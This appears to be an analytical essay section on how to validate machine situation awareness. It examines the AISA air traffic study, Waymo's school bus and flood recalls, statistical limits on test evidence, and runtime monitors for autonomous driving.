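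A controller who noticed a deviation immediately but spent 40 seconds on a more urgent problem would fail the first test even though she was aware of the deviation. The system issues messages and leaves others to act, so by the controllers' standard it would have failed whenever action was needed. The scoring also sometimes favours the controllers. If a controller overlooked a conflict but happened to resolve it by approving a climb, no alert went off and the scoring counted this as preserved SA. The AISA project had also collected controllers' self-ratings and answers to questions, but this comparison used only their performance.

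The table's conflict criterion is also odd because it can fail the system for a prediction that would justify a warning. If two aircraft will pass 2.8 miles apart and the module predicts four miles, the system fails, although four miles is still a conflict. Elsewhere, the article more sensibly defines failure as missing the pair altogether or predicting a distance above the required separation. How serious the system's ten failures were depends a good deal on which definition was used.

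Only missing messages counted against the system, so a program that constantly produced every possible message would have scored 100 percent on the first four indicators. Samardžić and colleagues do not report how many false alarms occurred, though false alarms could be a serious problem in practice. With 24 aircraft there are 276 pairs, and if the module wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, the controller would face about three false conflicts at every check. Samardžić and colleagues acknowledge that immediate messages can use up a controller's attention, and they want further work on when to send them.

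The perfect scores are also less surprising because the indicators were based on the system's own tasks. The project had identified 57 monitoring tasks and automated 46 of them. The researchers chose nine of the automated tasks and used them to define the five indicators, so every indicator was something the system could monitor. They adapted one indicator because the system was not connected to the labels on the controller's screen and could not detect whether she had accepted an aircraft. For that indicator, the system only had to register that the aircraft had called.

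The system uses rules for four indicators, which cover about 95 percent of the occasions. A rule that compares an aircraft's altitude with its assigned altitude should never miss a difference when the simulator supplies both numbers. A perfect score is a useful check that the programmers wrote the rule correctly, but it is weak evidence of awareness in real traffic, where a radar reading may be wrong or an instruction may never reach the database.

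Conflict detection is the most informative indicator because it requires a forecast. The system missed 10 of 78 conflicts. Samardžić and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy of the learned module, which they consider outside the scope of their article. But for anyone who relies on the system, these misses still count as failures of the whole system.

The system's lead on this indicator is small. It missed ten conflicts, and the controllers failed on 16. The article's abstract states that the system can identify and make up for every human lapse. If that is true, the two sets of failures don't overlap, and there were 26 conflicts on which exactly one side failed. A fair coin tossed 26 times would give a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 about a third of the time. If the controllers had instead also failed on all ten conflicts the system missed, the system's lead would be more convincing,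 but it would have caught only six of their 16 lapses. The published totals don't show how far the failures overlapped.

The article's statistical tests don't establish whether the human and machine scores differ. For one indicator, it reports *F*(1, 38) = 4.098 with *p* = 0.0127. An *F* value compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and 4.098 is the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level with this sample size. A *p* value of 0.0127 would require an *F* of about 6.8, so the article probably gives the threshold instead of the result. The other reported test, on all five indicators together, has consistent numbers (*F*(1, 198) = 4.074, *p* = 0.045), but it treats the 200 human and machine scores as independent, although they come from the same 20 exercises.

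The controllers were also at a disadvantage because they used an unfamiliar simulator without some of their usual safety alerts, and each did the work of two people. Samardžić and colleagues warn against comparing the controllers' results with their performance on the job. The system processed the recordings and did not have to keep up with live traffic.

The study still gives some reason to think the system would be useful. Controllers left 18 deviations uncorrected for more than 30 seconds, and a prompt message might have helped with several of them. To compare awareness, though, the researchers would need to test the controllers and the system on the same question. They could freeze the exercise at random moments, ask which pairs will lose separation in the next ten minutes, and count each side's missed conflicts and false alarms.

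### How AISA reached Level 5

Tukarić and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the comparison with controllers, graded the same system, AISA, on Jantsch and Tammemäe's scale from 0 to 5. They placed it "conditionally" at Level 5. The scale grades a system's design, so the rating would be the same even if AISA's conflict module missed half the conflicts.

At each level, Tukarić and colleagues chose the part of the system that best met the requirement and let it represent the whole. Level 2 requires regular assessment of the whole system, and they counted the checks on the conflict module, which compare its inputs with its training data and test whether its outputs are plausible. These checks are useful, but they assess only one component. Level 4 requires simulating actions, and they considered this met because somebody could run the conflict module repeatedly with altered values and pick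 the best result. For the recognition of peers required at Level 5, they counted the graph's data on the altitudes at which neighbouring control centres have agreed to receive aircraft.

Tukarić and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that specialised parts are common in both animals and machines. It is reasonable not to expect an eye to plan a route, but an animal's eye is connected to the parts that do the planning. Tukarić and colleagues say that AISA's parts were not yet fully integrated. Rating the whole system by its best part at each level makes sense only if the other parts can use what that part produces.

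The grade also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Tukarić and colleagues included the graph, the rules and the learned modules, and left out the simulator and the controller. Level 1 requires the system to work to reduce the gap between actual and desired values. AISA can report that an aircraft is below its assigned altitude, but only the controller can correct it. Tukarić and colleagues still counted the requirement as met, because the report influences what the controller does. This credits AISA with the work of a controller outside its boundary. Without that credit, AISA would probably have failed at Level 1. It would have met the requirement easily if the boundary had included the controller, but the grade would then describe a person and a computer together. Tukarić and colleagues acknowledge that a different boundary could lead to a different grade.

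The word "conditionally" in "conditionally Level 5" refers to the robustness condition. AISA checks that incoming data has the right form, but these checks catch only some errors. Robustness is required for Level 0 and every level above it, so by the same reasoning AISA has only partially reached Level 0. The published assessment supports both descriptions, but "partially Level 0" gives a very different impression from "conditionally Level 5".

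Tukarić and colleagues concede that stricter wording in the framework would exclude many automated systems, including AISA. They see this as a reason to keep the wording flexible and leave the details to each system's creators. This flexibility may be fine for a developer looking for weaknesses, and the exercise did identify the input checks as the first thing to improve. But it is a problem for a buyer or regulator, who needs two assessors to give the same grade.

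### The human pilot as a target

Neither AISA assessment specifies how much awareness is enough. McAree, Aitken and Veres (2018), in *Quantifying situation awareness for small unmanned aircraft*, address this with a statistical model for small drones. Pilots usually have to keep such drones in sight, and the model uses a pilot's SA under that condition as the target for a drone that flies further away.

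This target has a clear advantage over a scale of levels because it refers to an accepted practice and is measurable. For example, if pilots on the ground noticed an approaching light aircraft in time in 90 percent of trials, a drone would have to do at least as well in comparable trials. It wouldn't need separate components for perception, comprehension and projection. The drone and the pilot would also face the same question, unlike the two sides in the AISA study.

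The result would still depend on the choice of trials. Pilots see less in haze or against a low sun, so a drone could pass easily if many trials took place in those conditions. A drone and a pilot that miss aircraft at the same rate may also miss different kinds. The pilot might mostly miss small, distant aircraft, which leave some time for a second look. If the drone missed some large, nearby aircraft that any pilot would have seen, it would be more dangerous despite an identical score, so the testers would have to compare the kinds of failure as well as their number.

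## Why machine awareness is hard to validate

Validation shows that a system is adequate for its real use, while verification shows only that it meets its written specification. A system can pass verification and still be unfit for use if the specification left something out. A drone that notices approaching aircraft as often as a pilot does has passed a useful test, but a regulator still has to decide whether to let it fly over a town that differs from the test range in ways nobody has listed.

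Someone who wants to validate a machine's SA through testing has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The list of things the system must know to do its job safely is complete.
2. Testers can establish the ground truth for everything on the list.
3. The tests represent the operating conditions.
4. The internal states that the testers examined are the ones that control the system's actions.
5. The system in use doesn't differ from the tested one in any way that matters.
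6. In the tests, the system was right often enough.
7. So it will be right often enough in use.

Test results directly support only the sixth step, so the first five need separate evidence. Waymo's trouble with school buses illustrates how most of those five can fail.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses, in Texas and elsewhere, and then drove past them. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, according to Claims Journal, a car set off while a student was crossing the street.

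Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

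The first known case dates from 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the number of school buses their cars were passing. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

NHTSA's recall query of 6 November 2026, into 2,895 vehicles, concerns whether this fix was adequate. A query is not a finding that the fix failed. The regulator's statement that "a majority" of the incidents came after the fix may be weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo completed the fix, and the query came almost a year later. Hypothetically, if there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the following 50, most would have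 come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by nearly three-quarters. Bot Mutiny reports that the real total is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix helped a lot or hardly at all, though it clearly didn't end the incidents.

At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car's software sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the car waited, and another followed the car.

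To a bystander, the January incident would have looked much like those of the previous autumn, with a car stopping for a bus, waiting and then driving on. The immediate fault in the autumn was in the software's calculation about priority vehicles, while in January it was a human agent's wrong answer. Changing how the software ranks priority vehicles would not prevent an agent's mistake.

| Case | What the documents establish | What remains open |
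|---|---|---|
| Incidents that Waymo linked to the August 2025 release | By Waymo's account, the car slowed or stopped for the bus, and the software then calculated that it was in the way | Whether the prediction itself is now correct, or only its effect on the car |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | The car stopped and requested help; the agent gave a wrong answer; the car drove on | Why the software needed to ask, and why the agent answered "No" |
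| Other incidents after the fix | They make up most of those NHTSA identified | How many there were, and whether perception, comprehension, planning or a remote agent failed |
| Flooded roads, recalled in May 2026 | On faster roads, a car could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping | Whether the software underestimated the danger or responded badly to a correct estimate |

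The flood defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is a useful contrast because the report states that the car detected the hazard, which rules out a complete failure of perception. A video of a car driving into water could not rule that out.

Even Waymo's fuller explanation of the autumn incidents doesn't fit into one level of SA. Predicting that the bus driver wants to move is projection, and judging that the car is in the way is comprehension. Letting that judgement outweigh the stop signals is planning. The remedy Waymo describes changes the planning, so that the software no longer prioritises getting out of a school bus's way over staying stopped for it. This is sensible because it should work even when the prediction is wrong. But the wrong prediction could still cause trouble with other vehicles, such as fire engines.

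### What people meant and what they specified

People list what a system must know, and they leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) call the result a semantic gap, the difference between the functions people intend a system to have and those they specify. People's intentions are partly unspoken and ambiguous, and cover more cases than any explicit specification does.

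The instruction not to hold up buses shows how this happens. A human driver would understand that it doesn't apply to a bus that has stopped to let children cross the road, because the driver knows why buses get priority and why school buses have stop arms. Software has only the rule and whatever exceptions its developers wrote down or taught it. Waymo's developers certainly knew the law on school buses, and their cars did stop. But they seem to have missed that the instruction not to hold up buses could override that law.

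Burton and McDermid trace the gap to three sources: the unpredictability of the environment, the complexity of the system and its interactions with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions from people to software. This transfer explains why the problem is worse for machines than for human operators. Endsley and Rodgers could leave rules and procedures off their list for air traffic controllers because controllers already knew them, but a list for a machine has to include everything a trained person would already know.

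The car industry's main remedy is ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even though no part has broken. In the standard, a "triggering condition" is a situation that exposes a weakness in the system. For Waymo's cars, one such condition was waiting for a school bus while the software predicted that the driver of a priority vehicle wanted to get past. Developers search for triggering conditions, and for each one they find, they either change the design or restrict where the system operates. They then argue that the ones they haven't found are unlikely enough to be acceptable.

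That last argument is the weak point because, as Burton and McDermid note, the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the remaining risk. They expect some unknown triggering conditions to remain in any complex system. Combinations of circumstances inside and outside the system, such as an old courtesy feature, a new prediction method and a stationary bus, are the hardest to predict. They therefore want systems to be resilient, meaning able to cope with events that nobody foresaw. This goal is reasonable but hard to test, because anyone who writes a test for an event has foreseen it. A partial solution is to have one team invent hazards and keep them secret from the team that builds the system.

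A safety case makes the semantic gap easier to see. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers break the overall claim into smaller claims and attach evidence and assumptions to each. For stopped school buses, the smaller claims might be that the car detects the signals, that no other rule can make it move while they are active, and that remote agents don't release it by mistake. Tests in rain and darkness would support the first claim. The second needs a review of every rule that can start the car, and the third needs audits of the agents' answers. By the published accounts, the autumn incidents would refute the second claim and the January incident would refute the third, even if the evidence for detection was good.

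Writing the argument out this way gives critics specific claims to challenge. An outsider who reads "no other rule can make it move" may well ask about priority vehicles. However, a safety case can't record an assumption that nobody noticed, and a long, tidy document may persuade readers more than its evidence justifies. Burton and McDermid call doubts about the argument itself "assurance uncertainty", and distinguish them from uncertainty about what the system should do and about how its components will perform. The distinction matters because more testing mostly reduces uncertainty about performance. If the specification lacks a requirement, a car can fail to meet it in every test without anyone recording a failure.

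### Ground truth for meanings and for unrealised futures

Testers can usually establish the ground truth for perception. They can survey the position of a parked bus to within a few centimetres and compare it with the car's estimate. Comprehension is harder to validate because somebody has to decide what the scene means.

The law specifies what a car must do when a school bus has its stop arm extended. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the letter in which the regulator demanded data from Waymo, also covers cars that pass a bus whose behaviour indicates that it is preparing to load or unload, for example by starting to extend the arm. Two careful people could disagree about whether a bus that is slowing near a group of children already qualifies, and even more about how slowly a car should drive past a school at closing time.

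Testers usually ask several people to label each scene and measure how much they agree. In the hospital study, two experts agreed on the level of a situation awareness error in only two-thirds of cases, so a machine that disagreed with one of them in a third of cases might be no worse than the other expert. Testers can also score only the cases that a law or an explicit rule settles, which makes the scores less ambiguous but leaves out the scenes that are hardest to comprehend.

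Human labels can also be wrong. The Michigan agent answered "No" to whether a bus had active signals, and testers use this kind of human judgement as ground truth. If a tester had scored the car against that answer, driving past the bus would have counted as correct. The NTSB used better evidence from the cameras on the bus.

Projection is hard to validate because only one future happens. If a car predicts a 10 percent chance that a pedestrian will step into the road and she stays on the kerb, that outcome does not prove the forecast right or wrong. Testers can only collect many forecasts of 10 percent and check whether about a tenth of those pedestrians stepped out, which requires enough similar cases.

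Forecasts that depend on the car's own action are even harder to check. Once Waymo's car had driven off, nobody could observe whether staying would have held up a priority vehicle. A simulator can run both cases, but the simulated bus driver and children react according to a model of human behaviour. The tester is therefore comparing one forecast with another and has to validate the simulator as well.

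### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a car meets *n* stopped school buses in testing and handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

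*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the car encounters 3,000 buses without a failure, the results therefore support a failure rate below about one in 1,000. To support a rate below one in a million, it would need three million encounters without a failure. After a single failure, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the tester needs over 50% more encounters to support the same limit.

Total mileage is a poor substitute for the number of encounters. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the summary that opened the first investigation, states that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Most of those miles involved no school bus. NHTSA later asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number to use in the formula.

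The limit is much weaker for rare situations. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a bus half hidden behind a lorry, so the car meets about three such buses in 3,000 encounters. If it handles all three correctly, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. The car's record is then compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent for these buses, even though its overall rate looks excellent. If the company expands into a city with narrower streets, its cars may meet such buses far more often than they did in testing.

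Repeated trials are also often less informative than their number suggests. If the 3,000 encounters consist of 100 bus stops that the car passed 30 times each, and the car always does the same thing at the same stop, the tester has in effect run only 100 trials. The limit is then 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Real cases lie in between, since the light and the traffic change from day to day. The problem is worse in simulation, because a million runs of 200 scenes with slightly different speeds still cover only 200 scenes.

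Testers can improve on random driving by staging the rare cases. If a vehicle correctly handled 300 different half-hidden buses on a test track, the result would support a failure rate below 1 percent in that situation. To turn this into an overall failure rate, the tester has to estimate how often the situation occurs in traffic. Staging also works only for situations that somebody has thought of.

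The opposite approach is to restrict the operating conditions until the existing evidence covers them. After problems around construction zones in 2026, Waymo stopped its cars from using freeways until it had found and dealt with the causes, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, likewise asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at certain times, as a letter about the 19 Austin school bus incidents had requested. Such restrictions are crude, but unlike a software change, they protect children before anyone knows the cause.

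### Examining the state that controls the car

NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the school bus incidents synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. If these didn't fully explain what the car had done, Waymo was to add views of perception, planning or anything else that had influenced the decision. This was the right request because similar footage can have several explanations.

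But a recorded value may not be the one that controlled the action, as with the drone that had two distance estimates. Waymo's engineers could check their explanation by replaying an incident in simulation with the software's conclusion that the car was blocking a priority vehicle removed. If the simulated car still drives off, something else is wrong as well.

The January incident is also hard to assess because the decisive information came from outside the car. A tester who examined only the onboard software could have found that it stopped correctly, detected that it needed help and followed the answer it received. NHTSA allowed for this by defining the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle". It also asked what criteria the software and the remote agents use to decide that a car may proceed. The AISA project showed how much a grade can depend on where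 assessors draw a system's boundary. In this case the boundary should include the agent, the wording of the question and the picture on the agent's screen, because the car's behaviour depends on all three.

### Evidence that expires

A software update introduced a defect in Waymo's cars. They had waited properly for school buses in the summer but began driving past them in September, so any evidence from the summer was out of date. In its letter, NHTSA accordingly asks for the software version in use at each incident, in enough detail to identify individual updates, and for every relevant change since March 2020.

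Updates also limit how much evidence a version can accumulate. Suppose that Waymo's cars met one stopped school bus in every 5,000 miles. At two million miles a week that makes 400 encounters, so showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters, or 75 weeks without a failure. The August release was replaced after 11 weeks. Even a perfect record over that time would have supported only a limit of about one in 1,500. (The true frequency of encounters may be quite different, and school buses don't run in the holidays.)

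Developers therefore have to carry evidence over from one version to the next. The school bus defect shows the danger of retesting only the module that changed. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average than the old one, and the courtesy feature had not changed, but the combination of the two caused the failure. The case fits Ullrich and colleagues' warning that modules can exchange permissible values and still produce bad behaviour. It also fits Burton and McDermid's term "systemic failure", which means one that arises from interactions between components or with the environment.

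A better approach is to rerun a large library of past situations on the whole system after every change and investigate each difference in behaviour. The library should include cases the system has always handled well, because an engineer who changes a prediction method has no particular reason to check how the car handles school buses. Installing the update on a few cars first limits the damage from any faults the tests miss. Waymo released its fix in stages "following successful validation", but the recall report doesn't describe that validation.

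Systems that adapt while they run are even harder to validate. A self-aware rover that revises its model of its battery, or learns which slopes it can climb, may behave differently within days, even without a software update. Engineers can't verify every behaviour it might acquire, but they can try to verify limits on its adaptation, for example that it always keeps enough charge to survive the night, whatever it learns. That guarantee depends on the rover measuring its charge correctly.

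Burton and McDermid think that systems able to change their own goals should not do safety-related work in open environments, because nobody could assure that the new goals were appropriate. They also restrict their proposals to machine learning that performs specific tasks, which excludes end-to-end systems. This makes their approach more credible for the systems it covers, but several developers are moving towards end-to-end systems.

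### Checking while the system runs

If testing before release can't show whether a system's awareness is adequate, the system can keep checking it during operation. The simplest check uses the system's own confidence. If that confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the system is right, a planner can slow the car whenever confidence is low.

A system can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in the conditions that matter. Suppose a car makes 10,000 judgements about bus signals with 95 percent confidence, and 9,500 are right, so its overall calibration is perfect. If 100 of those judgements concern buses at dusk and only 60 of them are right, the other 9,900 are right 95.4 percent of the time, and the total doesn't reveal the problem. Testers have to check calibration separately for each condition that worries them, with enough cases of each.

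A second check is for unfamiliar inputs. Software can measure how far a scene lies from the training data, or how much the outputs of several networks differ, and switch to more cautious behaviour if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. If one scene in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the check flags 95 percent of these along with 1 percent of ordinary scenes, fewer than one alarm in ten is genuine. A car that stopped at every alarm would itself be a hazard. The check also doesn't address errors like those in the autumn incidents, in which the software drew the wrong conclusion from a familiar sight, a school bus with its lights flashing.

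Dynamic risk management is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, argue that many things developers can't know in advance can be known once the system is running, so part of the safety assurance should happen then. They want a system to continuously assess the risk in its current situation, including the risk of its intended actions, and its own ability to control that risk. It would then plan within those limits, act, and assess again.

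Situation awareness is attractive because it frees a system from always having to assume the worst. Take a car travelling at 15 m/s whose brakes take effect after half a second. If its designers assume a wet road and braking at 4 m/s², it needs 35.6 metres to stop. On a dry road, with braking at 7 m/s², it needs 23.6. A car that can tell that the road is dry can therefore safely drive 12 metres closer to an obstacle before braking. But if it mistakes a wet road for a dry one and brakes that late, it will hit the obstacle, whereas a car designed always to assume a wet road would have stopped in time.

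Schneider and colleagues admit that important parts are missing, because researchers have not settled which risk factors a system should track or how to combine them into a boundary between safe and unsafe. Common measures such as time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, ignore how people react to one another. They would also have missed the school bus violations, because a car that passes a stationary bus in the next lane isn't on a collision course with it. Waymo stressed that its cars' ability to detect and avoid people remained fully functional as the cars passed the buses.

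Remote assistance is also a runtime check, with a person as the fallback. In January the car stopped and requested help as intended, but the response depended on the remote agent's awareness of a street viewed from another state. Schneider and colleagues describe a related doubt about cars that hand control back to the driver, who may need more time to regain awareness than the car's perception can provide. A remote agent has to answer only one question, but may have just as little time to understand the scene.

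### An experiment with runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a system's decisions as it makes them and can replace a bad one with a safe fallback. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested whether monitors can catch commands that are harmless in the short term but wrong for the task. Their simulated car had to visit checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. The researchers corrupted its high-level commands, for example by making it skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted zone.

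Their monitor takes each command and predicts its consequences over several steps. If any predicted state is physically unsafe, or makes the rest of the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command and the car slows down and stays in its lane. They compared this monitor with four others and with no monitor, using 108 simulated runs for each.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Detection rate | Runs with a restricted-zone violation | Average fallbacks per run |
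|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Checks the mission's present state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving hazards only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, which adjusts paths to avoid collisions | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, which hands over to a simpler, verified controller | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving hazards and mission problems | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

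Of the two monitors that track the mission, the one that checked the present state detected many problems but produced no net increase in completed missions. Tsai and Hariri say this is because it often intervened too late. The one that looked ahead raised the completion rate by 29 percentage points, about half of the possible gain. Projection therefore seems much more useful to a monitor than an accurate view of the present.

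The zeros are less informative because three of the monitors had no information about checkpoints, zones or fuel, so they could not have detected a mission problem. The zeros do reflect practice, though, since many real monitors also check only for collisions. Such monitors would miss a car that pulls away from a stopped school bus too early, which is much the same kind of mistake as entering a restricted zone without hitting anything.

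The result probably makes the new monitor look better than it is. The researchers corrupted only the commands, not the monitor's information about the car and the mission. The monitor also applied the same kinds of rules that the experiment used to judge success. Even so, 27 percent of missions failed. The stated margin of eight or nine percentage points is about what 108 independent runs would give, but the 108 runs came from three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts. The real uncertainty is therefore likely to be larger, though a gap of 29 points would be hard to explain by chance alone.

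### Whether the monitor needs awareness too

A monitor can reject a dangerous command only if it detects the danger, so it seems to need situation awareness of its own, which also has to be validated. Schneider and colleagues concede much of this. Assessing risk in a complex situation often requires perception based on machine learning, the kind of component the monitor was supposed to guard against. If the monitor uses the main system's perception, it makes the same mistakes, as DART's collision-avoidance system did.

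The usual reply is that a monitor's task can be much simpler. The main system has to work out what everyone on the road is doing and find a good way through. A monitor may only need to detect whether anything solid is within stopping distance, and false alarms are tolerable because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. Schneider and colleagues accordingly describe several layers of supervision. The outer layers may use machine learning, while the last is simple enough for engineers to assure by traditional methods. Ideally, the outer layers work well enough that the last one never has to act.

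How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose that the main system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 situations, and that the monitor misses 1 percent of those errors. The combined failure rate is one in a million. Now suppose that half of the errors have a cause that blinds the monitor too, such as fog. The monitor then misses

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

of the errors, and the combined rate is about one in 20,000. Adding the monitor has only halved the risk.

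The 3/*n* rule also applies to monitors. To support a miss rate below 1 percent, a tester needs to show that the monitor caught all of 300 independent errors. If the main system makes one error in 10,000 situations, collecting 300 errors takes three million situations, as many as it would take to demonstrate the combined rate of one in a million directly. Testers can save time by injecting faults, as Tsai and Hariri did, but they have to show that the injected faults resemble real ones.

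Monitors are still useful despite this objection, but it limits what they can take over. They help most where a simple rule covers the danger and a cautious fallback exists. Stopped school buses are nearly an ideal case, since the rule is short and the car only has to stay where it is. A monitor for this case would have to detect the stop arm and the lights reliably, but would not need to predict what the bus driver intends. Its designers would also have to decide whether it may overrule a remote agent who answers "No".
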